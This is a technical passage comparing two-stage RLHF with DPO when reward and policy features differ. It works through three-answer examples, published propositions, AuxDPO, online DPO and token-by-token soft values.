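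## What each route returns when the features differ

When the reward features φ and the policy features ψ span different functions, reward fitting and DPO maximise the same likelihood over different sets of reward gaps. Each returns the best fit in its own set, and two-stage RLHF must then find a policy for its fitted reward. Each of these steps is a projection that picks the member of a class closest to some target, but the steps differ in how they measure closeness.

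### Fitting as projection

Suppose judges compare two answers n times and the first one wins a share p of the comparisons. A fitted reward predicts that it wins with probability q = σ(reward gap). Up to the overall factor of one over the number of comparisons, this pair adds n times

−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q) = h(p) + d(p‖q)

to the loss, where

h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p),

d(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log[(1−p)/(1−q)].

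The entropy h(p) depends only on the data, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the sum of n d(p‖q) over all compared pairs. Here d(p‖q) is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities p and q of heads, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Gopalan and colleagues prove this for DPO in their Proposition 1. They set p to the share of wins that the true reward predicts, as if the data were unlimited, and conclude that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards of the policy class, weighted by the comparison counts. Their proof gives the entropy the wrong sign, but this does not affect the result because the entropy does not depend on the policy. The argument also covers reward models. If the reference policy is log-linear, the only difference between the two methods is that reward fitting picks the closest reward in the span of φ, while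 DPO picks the closest in the span of ψ.

By the decomposition of the regularised value, the second stage of RLHF picks the log-linear policy π_θ with the smallest average KL divergence to the optimal policy for the fitted reward r̂. The comparison counts affect this choice only through r̂. The divergence covers every answer, including those nobody compared, and weights each by its probability under π_θ.

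Setting the derivatives to zero makes the contrast concrete. With one prompt and one policy feature, the DPO solution satisfies

Σ n (p − q) Δψ = 0,

where the sum runs over compared pairs and Δψ is the difference in the feature between the two answers. The second stage of RLHF satisfies

β(θ − θ₀) = Cov(ψ, r̂) / Var(ψ),

with the covariance and variance taken under π_θ itself. This is the slope of a least-squares regression of the fitted reward on the policy feature, in which each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy gives it. Shi and colleagues derive an equivalent form: the gradient of the regularised value matches that of a squared error in reward gaps, over pairs drawn from the current policy. DPO balances errors in predicted win probabilities over the pairs that judges happened to compare.

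If the searched set contains the true reward, one member reproduces every expected share of wins, and the weights have no effect as long as the comparisons link all the answers. If the set doesn't contain the true reward, the weights determine which errors remain in the fit.

### Three answers and four cases

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt, a uniform reference policy and three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so with unlimited data B beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 73% and B beats C 88%. Here β = 1.

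A narrow class has the single feature (1, −1, 0), so A is always as far above C as B is below it, or the reverse. It cannot represent the true reward, under which A and B both score higher than C. A full class has a separate feature for each answer and can represent any reward, or any policy that gives every answer nonzero probability. The reward class and the policy class can each be narrow or full, giving four cases. The table gives the regularised value, under the true reward, of the policy each route returns. The reference policy's value is 1.00.

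| Reward class | Policy class | Comparisons | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Any counts | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Full | Narrow | Equal counts | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Full | Narrow | A with C ten times as often | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| Narrow | Full | Equal counts | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Narrow | Full | A with C ten times as often | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| Narrow | Narrow | Equal counts | 1.11 | 1.11 |
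| Narrow | Narrow | A with C ten times as often | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With both classes full, each route finds the optimal policy (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), whose value is log[(e + e² + 1)/3] = 1.31.

When only the policy is narrow, the reward model learns the true reward. The second stage then solves the regression condition above and finds θ = −0.995, which gives the policy (0.09, 0.66, 0.25). No policy in the class has a higher regularised value. With equal counts, DPO solves

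2[0.269 − σ(2θ)] + [0.731 − σ(θ)] − [0.881 − σ(−θ)] = 0,

where the three terms come from the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C. The solution is θ = −0.426, and the policy is (0.21, 0.48, 0.31). DPO moves less because A's wins over C push θ up with the full weight of their pair. In the second stage of RLHF, A has little influence on the slope, because the policy gives A only 9% of the time.

When only the reward is narrow, DPO is the route that recovers the optimal policy. The reward model fits ω = −0.426, the same value as before because it solves the same equation, and the optimal policy for that reward is again (0.21, 0.48, 0.31).

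With both classes narrow, the two routes agree, as the equivalence proof requires, and they share any error that the comparison counts cause.

### A reversed preference and the comparison counts

When judges compare A with C ten times as often as either other pair, DPO with the narrow class returns θ = 0.401 and the policy (0.47, 0.21, 0.32). B, the best answer, becomes the least likely, and A becomes the most likely. The implicit reward predicts that A beats B in 69% of comparisons, but the true figure is 27%. This happens because judges mostly report that A is better than C, and the class can raise A above C only by lowering B.

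The expected reward before the KL penalty is also lower than the reference policy's, at 0.90 against 1.00. This happens for every positive θ, since the difference is (e^−θ − 1)/(1 + e^θ + e^−θ). Gopalan and colleagues point out that the usual explanations don't apply, because the calculation assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and the reference policy covers every answer, giving each a probability of one third.

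Their argument assumes large β because it uses a linear approximation to the set of implicit rewards near the reference policy. For log-linear policies that set is already linear, and the fitted reward gaps do not depend on β, so the reversal occurs at every β. A smaller β makes it worse because the policy moves further in the wrong direction.

The fit depends heavily on which pairs judges compare:

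| Comparisons | θ | Policy (A, B, C) | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A with B | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) | 1.12 |
| Only B with C | −2.00 | (0.02, 0.87, 0.12) | 1.09 |
| Only A with C | 1.00 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 0.58 |
| All pairs equally | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.11 |
| B with C five times as often | −0.99 | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) | 1.15 |
| A with C ten times as often | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.84 |

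The sign of θ changes when judges compare A with C about 3.65 times as often as either other pair. At that ratio, DPO returns the reference policy, however many comparisons they make. If they compare B with C about five times as often as either other pair, DPO returns almost exactly the policy that RLHF finds with a full reward model. A developer cannot aim for this ratio in advance, because calculating it requires the true reward.

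Two-stage RLHF with a full reward model does not have this problem. Gopalan and colleagues note that with an accurate reward it would raise the expected reward on any policy class. The reference policy belongs to the class and has no KL penalty, so the chosen policy must have at least as high a regularised value. Its expected reward is therefore higher than the reference policy's by at least its own KL penalty. But this guarantee applies only to the reward used in the second stage. With a narrow reward model, RLHF also scores 0.84, even with a full policy class.

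A full class removes the dependence on counts only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues observe that the optimum can then stay the same however the compared answers are sampled, but they call this invariance fragile. The first three-answer data, with win shares of 60%, 80% and 70%, do not fit the model exactly. With full classes and the same win shares, comparing A with C ten times as often would change the policy from (0.46, 0.40, 0.14) to (0.42, 0.41, 0.17) on both routes. This shift is small compared with the reversal above because a full class fits these shares fairly well.

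### Which route does better under unlimited data

Shi and colleagues classify the general case by whether the reward class contains the true reward r* and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy π*. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons between pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy. The better route is the one whose policy has the higher regularised value.

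| Contains r*? | Contains π*? | Relation between the classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any | Both routes reach the optimum (Proposition 1) |
| Yes | No | Any | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better (Proposition 3) |
| No | Yes | Any | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better (Proposition 5) |
| No | No | Same implied rewards | The routes are equal (Proposition 6) |
| No | No | Reward class strictly smaller | Either can be better (Proposition 8) |
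| No | No | Reward class strictly larger | Either can be better (Proposition 9) |

They do not classify the remaining possibility, in which neither class contains the truth and each can express some rewards that the other cannot.

The inequalities in Propositions 3 and 5 have short proofs. If the reward model recovers r*, the second stage maximises the true regularised value over the policy class. DPO's policy belongs to the same class, so its value can't be higher. If the policy class contains π*, DPO recovers π*, and no policy has a higher value. Both arguments hold for any comparison counts that determine all the reward gaps.

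To show that RLHF can be strictly better than DPO, Shi and colleagues use three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards (r, r, 0) and a uniform reference policy. C's policy feature is halfway between A's and B's, so the policy feature is the narrow feature (1, −1, 0) up to scale and an added constant. The reward class contains the true reward. A's wins over C push θ up and B's equally frequent wins over C push it down, so DPO stays at θ = 0 and gives C, the worst answer, probability one third for every r and β.

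The policy class can do better by picking either good answer and dropping the other. For this example the regression condition of the second stage has the solutions θ = 0 and

r/β = θ (cosh θ + 2)/sinh θ.

The right-hand side is 3 in the limit θ → 0 and grows as θ moves away from zero. If r is at most 3β, RLHF therefore returns the uniform policy, as DPO does. Above that threshold, RLHF returns a non-uniform policy. With r = 1 and β = 0.25, the solutions are θ = ±3.60, and the positive one gives the policy (0.973, 0.001, 0.027). Its regularised value is 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. Both solutions have the same regularised value, so the problem doesn't determine whether RLHF favours A or B.

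Proposition 5 swaps the classes. A narrow reward model gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF returns the uniform policy, while DPO with a full policy class returns π*.

The examples behind Proposition 8 are more artificial. In one, the policy class contains every distribution except π* itself, so DPO can come arbitrarily close to π*. In the other, the reward class contains a single reward, which leads to a better policy than DPO's. Either method can also do better with linear classes if the comparison counts may vary. With the same rewards (1, 2, 0), the narrow policy class and a reward model that has no features, RLHF returns the reference policy, with a value of 1.00, because the reward model scores every answer equally. DPO's policy has a value of 1.11 with equal counts and 0.84 when judges compare A with C ten times as often.

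For Proposition 9, the true rewards are (1, 1, 0), and the reward class contains every reward that the policy class can express plus (2, 2, 0). The extra reward exaggerates the gaps but predicts the choices better than a constant reward, so reward learning selects it. With no further restriction on the log-linear policy, RLHF then learns to avoid the worst answer while DPO stays uniform. To construct a case where DPO does better, Shi and colleagues allow only policies whose log-odds of A against B are at least 20, and set β = 0.1. DPO then reaches log-odds of 20, which is close to the best value for the true reward, while RLHF reaches about 40. This proves the proposition, but the two policies' regularised values differ by only about 0.000005 because both give A almost every time.

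Shi and colleagues generalize from these cases that DPO's policy is the best in its class for its own implicit reward, just as RLHF's is for the fitted reward, so any difference in performance reflects the quality of the two rewards. This is correct if quality means the value of the resulting policy under the true reward, but not if it means how well the reward predicts recorded choices. On the comparisons that overrepresent A and C, the narrow class's best fit is θ = 0.401, which has a higher likelihood than θ = −0.995 but leads to a much worse policy.

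### Nested features that both contain the true reward

When the true reward is linear in φ, and ψ can express everything φ can and more, both routes converge to π*. With finite data their errors differ, because DPO estimates parameters that the reward model fixes correctly in advance.

In the previous section's example, three answers are equally good, the reference policy is uniform, β = 1 and each pair is compared equally often. When the policy has a separate feature for each answer, DPO's expected shortfall is 4/(3n), as found there. RLHF's is 2/(3n) when its reward model has the single feature (2, 1, 0). DPO's shortfall is twice as large because DPO estimates two independent gaps and the reward model estimates one. After 100 comparisons, the shortfalls are about 0.013 for DPO and 0.007 for RLHF.

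In general, a correct restriction on the reward can't increase the error of maximum likelihood in large samples. This agrees in part with Nika and colleagues, who say that RLHF's statistical advantage is more apparent when the reward has far fewer features than the policy. Here both regularised shortfalls fall as 1/n, so DPO does not overtake RLHF when n is large, although their bounds suggest that it does.

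If the reward features are richer than the policy features and both contain the true reward, RLHF estimates extra parameters that its second stage then projects away. The projection can remove all the extra noise. For example, when the reward model has the three separate features and the policy has the single one, both routes have an expected shortfall of 2/(3n) if the counts are equal. The projection is less effective when the counts are lopsided. If 90% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are between B and C, the expected shortfall is 4/(3n) for DPO and 3.7/n for RLHF. The reward model has to estimate the gap between B and C from a tenth of the data, whereas DPO's single feature makes that gap equal to the gap between A and B, so every comparison helps estimate both.

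A restriction that is slightly wrong can still help in small samples. In the example with the one-feature reward model and the full policy, suppose B is better than the other two answers by a small amount δ. By symmetry, the best fit using the feature (2, 1, 0) gives all three answers the same reward. Two-stage RLHF therefore has a shortfall of about δ²/9 that does not shrink with more data, in addition to its estimation error of 2/(3n). DPO can represent the true reward, so it has only its estimation error of 4/(3n). The two methods have equal expected shortfalls when n is about 6/δ². For δ = 0.2, where judges prefer B to each other answer 55% of the time, RLHF has the smaller expected shortfall with fewer than about 150 comparisons, and DPO does with more.

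### When the true reward is not linear

Nika and colleagues study a reward model that cannot express the true reward, in section 6 of their comparison. They suppose that some linear reward is within ε of the true reward at every prompt and answer. Apart from D, the loss due to the KL penalty, their bounds are of order

- √(d_R/n) + 2ε for two-stage RLHF (Theorem 6.1),
- d_P/(βn) + min{ 2ε, β KL(π_θ*‖π*) } for DPO (Theorem 6.2),

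where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy, and constant factors on the KL term are left out. They conclude that RLHF can't avoid the error from the reward model, while DPO can reduce its extra term by lowering β in proportion to 1/√n.

The conclusion depends on the section's opening assumption that the optimal policy π* is log-linear. If the reference policy is also log-linear, the true reward must equal β(θ* − θ₀) · ψ up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The true reward is then linear in the policy features but not in the reward features. This is the narrow reward with a full policy in the example above, and Proposition 5 of Shi and colleagues covers it. With matched features, the true reward can't be linear in one set and not the other, because a reward that is linear in ψ is also linear in φ, apart from the prompt-only term. DPO's advantage in this section therefore comes only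 from giving the policy richer features than the reward model.

Under the assumption, π_θ* equals π*, so the KL term is zero at every temperature. The advice to lower β matters only if π* is not log-linear. In their discussion, however, Nika and colleagues describe π_θ* as the best log-linear fit to the optimal policy, which suggests that the two could differ.

If the features differ, lowering β may not help. The best log-linear policy loses β KL(π_θ*‖π*) in regularised value relative to π*, and π* itself changes with β. Suppose the rewards are (0, 0, 1), so the best answer, C, has the middle value of the narrow feature. The narrow policy class can never give C more than a third of the probability, and its best policy is uniform at every temperature. That policy loses 0.12 at β = 1, 0.56 at β = 0.1 and 0.66 at β = 0.01. Nika and colleagues assume that the KL divergence stays bounded as β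 falls, but here it grows from 0.12 at β = 1 to 66 at β = 0.01.

Even when the divergence is bounded, DPO need not approach π_θ*, because it converges to the count-weighted projection instead. The rewards (1, 1, 0) with the narrow policy class show the difference. As β falls, the best log-linear policy comes to pick one good answer, π* divides its probability between the two, and the divergence tends to log 2. DPO remains uniform throughout:

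| Temperature β | Value lost by the best log-linear policy | Value lost by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.33 |

If the bound in Theorem 6.2 applied here, its KL term would vanish as β falls, but DPO's loss grows towards one third.

The bound for RLHF has a similar flaw, even when π* is log-linear. ε measures the error of the best linear reward, but the reward model returns the reward that is closest when each pair is weighted by how often it was compared. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are (0.25, 1, 0), the policy class is full, and the reward model can add a constant to the narrow feature. The reward (0, 2/3, 1/3) is in the class and within 1/3 of the true reward at every answer, so 2ε is at most 0.67. If judges compare A with C a hundred times as often as either other pair, the fitted weight on the feature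 is about 0.22, which puts A above C and C above B. At β = 0.05 the second stage then gives A 99% of the time. The regularised value is 0.75 below the best, which exceeds 2ε, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not reduce the gap.

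## Attempts to close the gap when the policy features are too poor

When the policy features cannot express the true reward, DPO converges to the count-weighted projection described in the previous section. More comparisons in the same proportions bring the estimate closer to that projection, which is generally not the best policy in the class.

In the previous section's example, the rewards were (1, 2, 0), the policy feature was (1, −1, 0), the reference policy was uniform and β was 1. DPO wrongly favoured A over B when judges compared A with C ten times as often as either other pair. With 24 comparisons in those proportions, DPO makes this mistake about 85% of the time, and with 120 it does so more than 99% of the time. Since more comparisons in the same proportions don't fix the mistake, a developer has to change the loss, the pairs that judges compare, or the model classes.

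### Two-stage RLHF close to the reference policy

Gopalan and colleagues change the loss. They begin with the second stage of RLHF when β is large, so that the policy stays close to the reference policy. Near θ₀ they approximate the expected reward by a linear function of θ and the KL penalty by a quadratic one. For a log-linear policy, the maximum of the approximate objective is

θ = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ c.

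Here F is the covariance matrix of the policy features under the reference policy and c lists the covariance of each feature with the reward, both averaged over prompts. This is a natural-gradient step, in which c is the gradient of the expected reward, F⁻¹ adjusts it for the curvature of the KL penalty, and 1/β is the step size. The exact solution in the previous section has the same form, but its covariances are taken under the final policy, which is unknown until the problem is solved. In the example, the feature has variance 2/3 and covariance −1/3 with the reward, so the step gives θ = −1/(2β).

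Many rewards lead to the same step, because the reward enters only through c, and adding any function δ(x,y) that is uncorrelated with every feature under the reference policy leaves c unchanged. In the example, these are the functions that give A and B the same value. The rewards (1, 2, 0), (−½, ½, 0) and (0, 1, 5) therefore all give θ = −1/(2β), although C is the best answer under the last one. Near the uniform policy, changing θ moves probability between A and B but barely changes the probability of C.

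Gopalan and colleagues prove that each such family of rewards contains exactly one linearised implicit reward, which has the smallest mean square under the reference policy of any member. In the example, this reward is (−½, ½, 0) at every β. DPO also returns a reward from the implicit set, but it returns the one that best fits the recorded choices, which usually belongs to a different family.

The analysis linearises the implicit reward and uses a quadratic approximation to the regularised value. For log-linear policies, the linearisation is exact up to terms that depend only on the prompt, so only the quadratic approximation introduces error, and that error grows as β falls.

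### AuxDPO

AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each answer inside the DPO loss. It fits θ and δ together, constraining δ to be uncorrelated with every policy feature under the reference policy. Every reward is the sum of an implicit reward and such a δ, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. With unlimited comparisons that link all the answers, the fitted sum therefore matches the true reward up to such a term, regardless of how the comparisons are divided among pairs of answers. θ then equals the natural-gradient step for the true reward.

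So AuxDPO is close to two-stage RLHF in another form. The implicit reward and δ together amount to a reward model with a separate parameter for each answer, and the constraint on δ performs an approximate second stage. In the example, θ depends only on the fitted gap between A and B:

| Temperature β | θ from AuxDPO | Best θ in the class | Regularised value, AuxDPO | Regularised value, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
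| 4 | −0.125 | −0.143 | 1.023 | 1.024 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.995 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | −2.00 | −7.99 | 1.59 | 1.73 |

At β = 1 with equal counts, AuxDPO has a value of 1.12, only slightly above DPO's 1.11. With the lopsided counts, AuxDPO's value stays at 1.12, while DPO's falls to 0.84.

A developer could remove the remaining error by repeating the fit, each time requiring δ to be uncorrelated with the features under the latest policy instead of the reference policy. At β = 1, successive fits would give θ = −0.50, −0.75, −0.87 and −0.94, approaching −0.995. When the fits stop changing, θ satisfies the exact condition for the second stage of RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues do only the first of these fits.

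In a test on these three answers, with 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each other pair, AuxDPO had an expected reward of 1.199, compared with 0.895 for DPO and 0.969 for both IPO and DPOP. DPOP is a DPO variant with an extra term that encourages high probabilities for preferred answers. The reference policy's expected reward is 1. With ten comparisons of each pair, AuxDPO had an expected reward of 1.20, DPO 1.17 and IPO 1.03.

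### AuxDPO on language models

For a language model, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Attach two trainable numbers to each comparison, one δ for the winner and one for the loser.
2. Compute the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for each of these answers.
3. Add the δ gap to the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss.
4. Penalise the squared length of the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by its δ.
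5. Train the model and the δ values together.

The penalty in step 4 replaces the constraint on δ. When few parameters are trainable, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint exactly instead. In their large runs, they apply the penalty to one batch of comparisons at a time.

This version departs from the theory because the trained δ values break the constraint to some extent. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the training set has answers. Unless the answers' gradients are linearly dependent, the only δ that satisfies the constraint is zero, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this trivial solution by adding a small term that rewards larger δ values, which they cap at 1. The trained δ values may work partly as slack variables, which reduce the influence of comparisons that the policy fits badly.

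The results are nevertheless consistently better than DPO's. Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three models and measured how often each gave the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one. They used two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench v2, which has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They trained either on 80% of the benchmark itself or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO:

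| Model | MMLU-Pro, trained on the benchmark | MMLU-Pro, trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench v2, trained on the benchmark | RewardBench v2, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

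AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, but IPO beat AuxDPO with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. When Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, it got 39.3% right with AuxDPO, 32.6% with DPOP, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. The base model got 25.4%.

The experiments show that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but they don't test whether it approaches the RLHF policy, because none of the baselines was two-stage RLHF. The constraint on δ also refers to answers drawn from the reference model, whereas the answers compared in MMLU-Pro are the benchmark's own options. AuxDPO needed about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs in the 8B run, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

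### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO changes the data. Drawing new pairs from the current policy brings DPO's weighting of errors closer to that of RLHF's second stage.

Shi and colleagues compare the gradient of the DPO loss with the gradient of the regularised value. The first contains the difference between two win probabilities, σ(true gap) − σ(implicit gap), and the second contains the difference between the gaps themselves. When the gaps are close, the difference in probabilities is about σ′(implicit gap) times the difference in gaps. The PILAF sampler of Feng and colleagues draws pairs at rates that cancel this factor, so online DPO follows the gradient of the regularised value up to a second-order error. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, the gaps become equal and the error disappears. If the features are too poor, some implicit gaps stay wrong and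 the gradient error remains.

In the example with rewards (1, 2, 0) and β = 1, DPO on equal counts reaches a regularised value of 1.109, while the best value in the class is 1.154. Fresh pairs close most of that difference. If every round uses only pairs drawn independently from the current policy, online DPO settles at θ = −0.87, with a value of 1.152. With the PILAF sampler, it settles at θ = −0.73, with a value of 1.146.

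Proposition 4 of Shi and colleagues shows that fresh pairs can also fail completely. They reuse their example with two equally good answers, A and B, but now set the rewards to 12 for A and B and 0 for the third answer, with β = 1. They limit the log-odds of A against B to between −4 and 4. They calculate numerically that DPO and online DPO with the PILAF sampler both return the uniform policy, whose value is 8. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward moves to one of the limits, where the policy mostly gives one of the good answers and has a value of 9.93.

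The cause is that win shares cannot exceed 1. Let p be the share of comparisons that a good answer wins against C. Expanding the gradient around the uniform policy shows that fresh pairs push the policy away from uniform only if

2p − 1 > 3β/2.

The left side is always below 1, so at β = 1 no reward is large enough for online DPO to leave the uniform policy. Two-stage RLHF leaves it as soon as the good answers' reward exceeds 3β. The difference is small when rewards are modest. With rewards (1, 1, 0) and β = 0.25, DPO on a fixed dataset stays uniform, but online DPO, which draws pairs from the current policy, reaches θ = ±3.61, and RLHF reaches ±3.60. Proposition 4 proves that fresh pairs don't always help, but it uses rewards so large that a good answer loses to C about six times in a million.

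### Would refitting the reward give the same result?

Proposition 7 of Shi and colleagues covers matched classes that contain neither the true reward nor the optimal policy. They keep the features and limits but change the rewards to (24, 12, 0). On pairs from the uniform reference policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF both return the policy (0.59, 0.13, 0.28), with a value of 15.6. Online DPO, which draws pairs from its current policy, reaches the upper limit and returns (0.87, 0.02, 0.12), with a value of 20.3.

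Here, by Kang's round-by-round argument, a reward model of the same class would lead to the same policy as online DPO if it were refitted on online DPO's pairs with the corresponding limit on its parameter.

Refitting on new pairs does not make DPO and RLHF agree in the setting of Proposition 4, because the reward and policy classes there do not match. The reward class already contains the true reward, so new pairs change neither the fitted reward nor the RLHF policy, while online DPO stays uniform. Kang's guarantee that the fitted reward quickly identifies the best answer does not cover online DPO here, because it requires the fitted class to contain the true reward, and DPO's class does not.

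Repeated sampling also has its own risks. Chen and colleagues study rounds in which a share λ of the sampling distribution comes from the current policy. Developers may also move the reference policy towards the current policy, by an amount α from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues analyse IPO with a separate parameter for every answer, so their analysis does not involve poor features.

Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a. If everything starts near the uniform policy, the policy oscillates without settling whenever

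α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With a fixed reference policy, all pairs drawn from the current policy and a = 0.25, this happens when β is below 0.144. Their general convergence condition guarantees that the policy settles when β is above 0.217. If the answers instead have a consistent order, the policy concentrates on the best one as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

Chen and colleagues used the ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset of human feedback, to build preference matrices for sets of four answers. They found 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 with a strong order. On average, oscillation in the matrices with cycles and concentration in those with a strong order increased with both α and λ/β. They report the same qualitative results from a parallel analysis of DPO.

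When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has its own parameter and data is unlimited, the sampling distribution has no effect on DPO, and moving the reference policy makes the learned policy converge to the optimal one for temperature β(1 − α). Moving the reference halfway in each round (α = 1/2) is therefore equivalent to halving the temperature.

### Larger policy and reward classes

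The most direct remedy is to add features that let the policy express the reward, such as a second independent feature in the three-answer example.

Adding only some of the missing features is less reliable for DPO. With no features at all, DPO returns the reference policy, whose value is 1.00. Adding the feature (1, −1, 0) lowers the value to 0.84 when judges mostly compare A with C. The second stage of RLHF can't lose value this way if the reward is accurate, because the larger policy class still contains all the old policies.

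Adding the fitted reward as one extra policy feature is always enough to close the gap in two-stage RLHF. The second stage would give this feature weight 1/β, leave the other weights at θ₀, and return the best unrestricted policy for that reward. This is hard to do exactly with language models because the normalising sum still runs over every possible text.

Shi and colleagues tested strong and weak classes with GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question-and-answer samples. A separate GPT-2-large model trained to score harmlessness served as the true reward. The strong reward model was this scorer itself. For the weak reward model, they trained only a linear output layer and the last block of the fine-tuned model, and froze the rest. They trained the whole strong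 policy but froze the first half of the weak policy's blocks. The DPO method was online DPO, and they ran each experiment with three random seeds:

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF gains a clear advantage as the reward scale rises from 0.4 to 4 |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF does better |
| Weak | Strong | DPO does better |
| Weak | Weak | DPO does better |

The second and third rows match the theory. In the last row, where either method could do better in principle, Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to a reward model that was less expressive than the policy.

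The first row is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the policy class contained the optimal policy and training had converged, both methods would have reached it at every reward scale. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the second-order error in online DPO's gradient, but that error vanishes at the optimum. The result suggests that training stopped early or that even the fully trainable model could not represent the optimal policy.

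The weak-reward conditions also change more than the size of the class. The weak reward model was trained on the dataset's safety comparisons, while the separate scorer defined the true reward. A mismatch between those comparisons and the scorer could have hurt RLHF even with a large enough reward model. If the scorer also labelled online DPO's new pairs, as its role suggests, DPO had better information as well as a richer class.

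The experiments are consistent with the theory's predictions about which method performs better, but they use one small model and one dataset, a limit Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They cite larger published experiments with similar results, including one with Llama models in which RLHF beat DPO when RLHF had a perfect reward signal.

Gopalan and colleagues also varied the policy class by training the last 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a model's blocks, with 20 random seeds per setting. Accuracy generally rose with the share of blocks trained, with smaller gains beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was pronounced when they trained only the last block or a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights), as one would expect if poor policy features cause DPO's errors. But AuxDPO also beat DPO when all the weights were trainable, so limited capacity may not be the only reason.

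## Language models that share features but choose token by token

Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network, but the two don't have matched features because the network computes a reward and a probability in different ways.

The reward model applies its linear layer once, to the hidden state at the end of the answer. The policy produces a hidden state h(x,s) after the prompt x and each prefix s (the tokens written so far). It then gives each token v in the vocabulary a score U_v · h(x,s), called a logit, where U_v is a list of weights belonging to that token, and normalises the scores into probabilities for the next token. For an answer with tokens a₁, a₂, … and prefixes s₁, s₂, … before them,

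log π(y|x) = Σ_t { U_{a_t} · h(x,s_t) − log Σ_v exp( U_v · h(x,s_t) ) }.

A log-linear policy over whole answers has one normalising constant per prompt, which cancels between the preferred and rejected answers. A language model that chooses token by token has one at every position. The first depends only on the prompt, so it still cancels, but later ones also depend on the tokens already chosen and differ once the two answers diverge. The logarithms of these differing constants stay in the DPO loss, and they are not linear in the weights even if the hidden states are fixed.

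### What the early tokens have to encode

The whole-answer optimum πᵣ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the same as before. To see what it requires of each token, define the soft value of a prefix s as

V(s) = β log( average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's completions of s ).

Add up πᵣ over all answers that begin with s. The total is μ(s) exp(V(s)/β)/Z, where μ(s) is the probability that a reference answer begins with s. Dividing the total for s followed by token a by the total for s gives the next-token probability:

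πᵣ(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( [V(sa) − V(s)]/β ).

The probabilities must sum to one, which gives a recursion:

V(s) = β log Σ_a μ(a|s) exp( V(sa)/β ), with V(y) = r(y) for a complete answer.

One computes the soft value by starting from the rewards of finished answers and working backwards. It lies between the average and the highest reward among the possible completions, near the average when β is large and near the highest when β is small.

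Shi and colleagues derive this recursion for DPO, following *From r to Q* (2024). *From r to Q* treats each token as an action and shows that a language model's logits at the DPO optimum are a Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of an action, including everything that follows it. The paper also proves that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one, though the reward for a given Q-function may not be smooth.

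*2D-DPO* (2024), which adapts DPO to feedback on parts of an answer, explains that when the token terms β log[πᵣ(a|s)/μ(a|s)] add up along an answer, the soft values of the intermediate prefixes cancel. The sum is r(y) minus the soft value of the empty prefix, which depends only on the prompt. So the DPO loss is still correct for a model that writes token by token. The recursion matters when the policy is restricted, because the policy's weights then have to represent the soft values as well as the reward.

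### Two tokens

Suppose an answer has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the reward is 2 for (0,1) and 0 for the other three answers.

If the first token is 0, the soft value is log[(1 + e²)/2] = 1.434. If it is 1, the soft value is 0. The optimal log-odds of 0 against 1 for the first token are therefore 1.434, which gives token 0 probability 0.81. After a 0, the second token is 1 with probability 0.88, and after a 1 the two tokens are equally likely. The answer (0,1) therefore has probability 0.71, and each of the others has probability 0.096.

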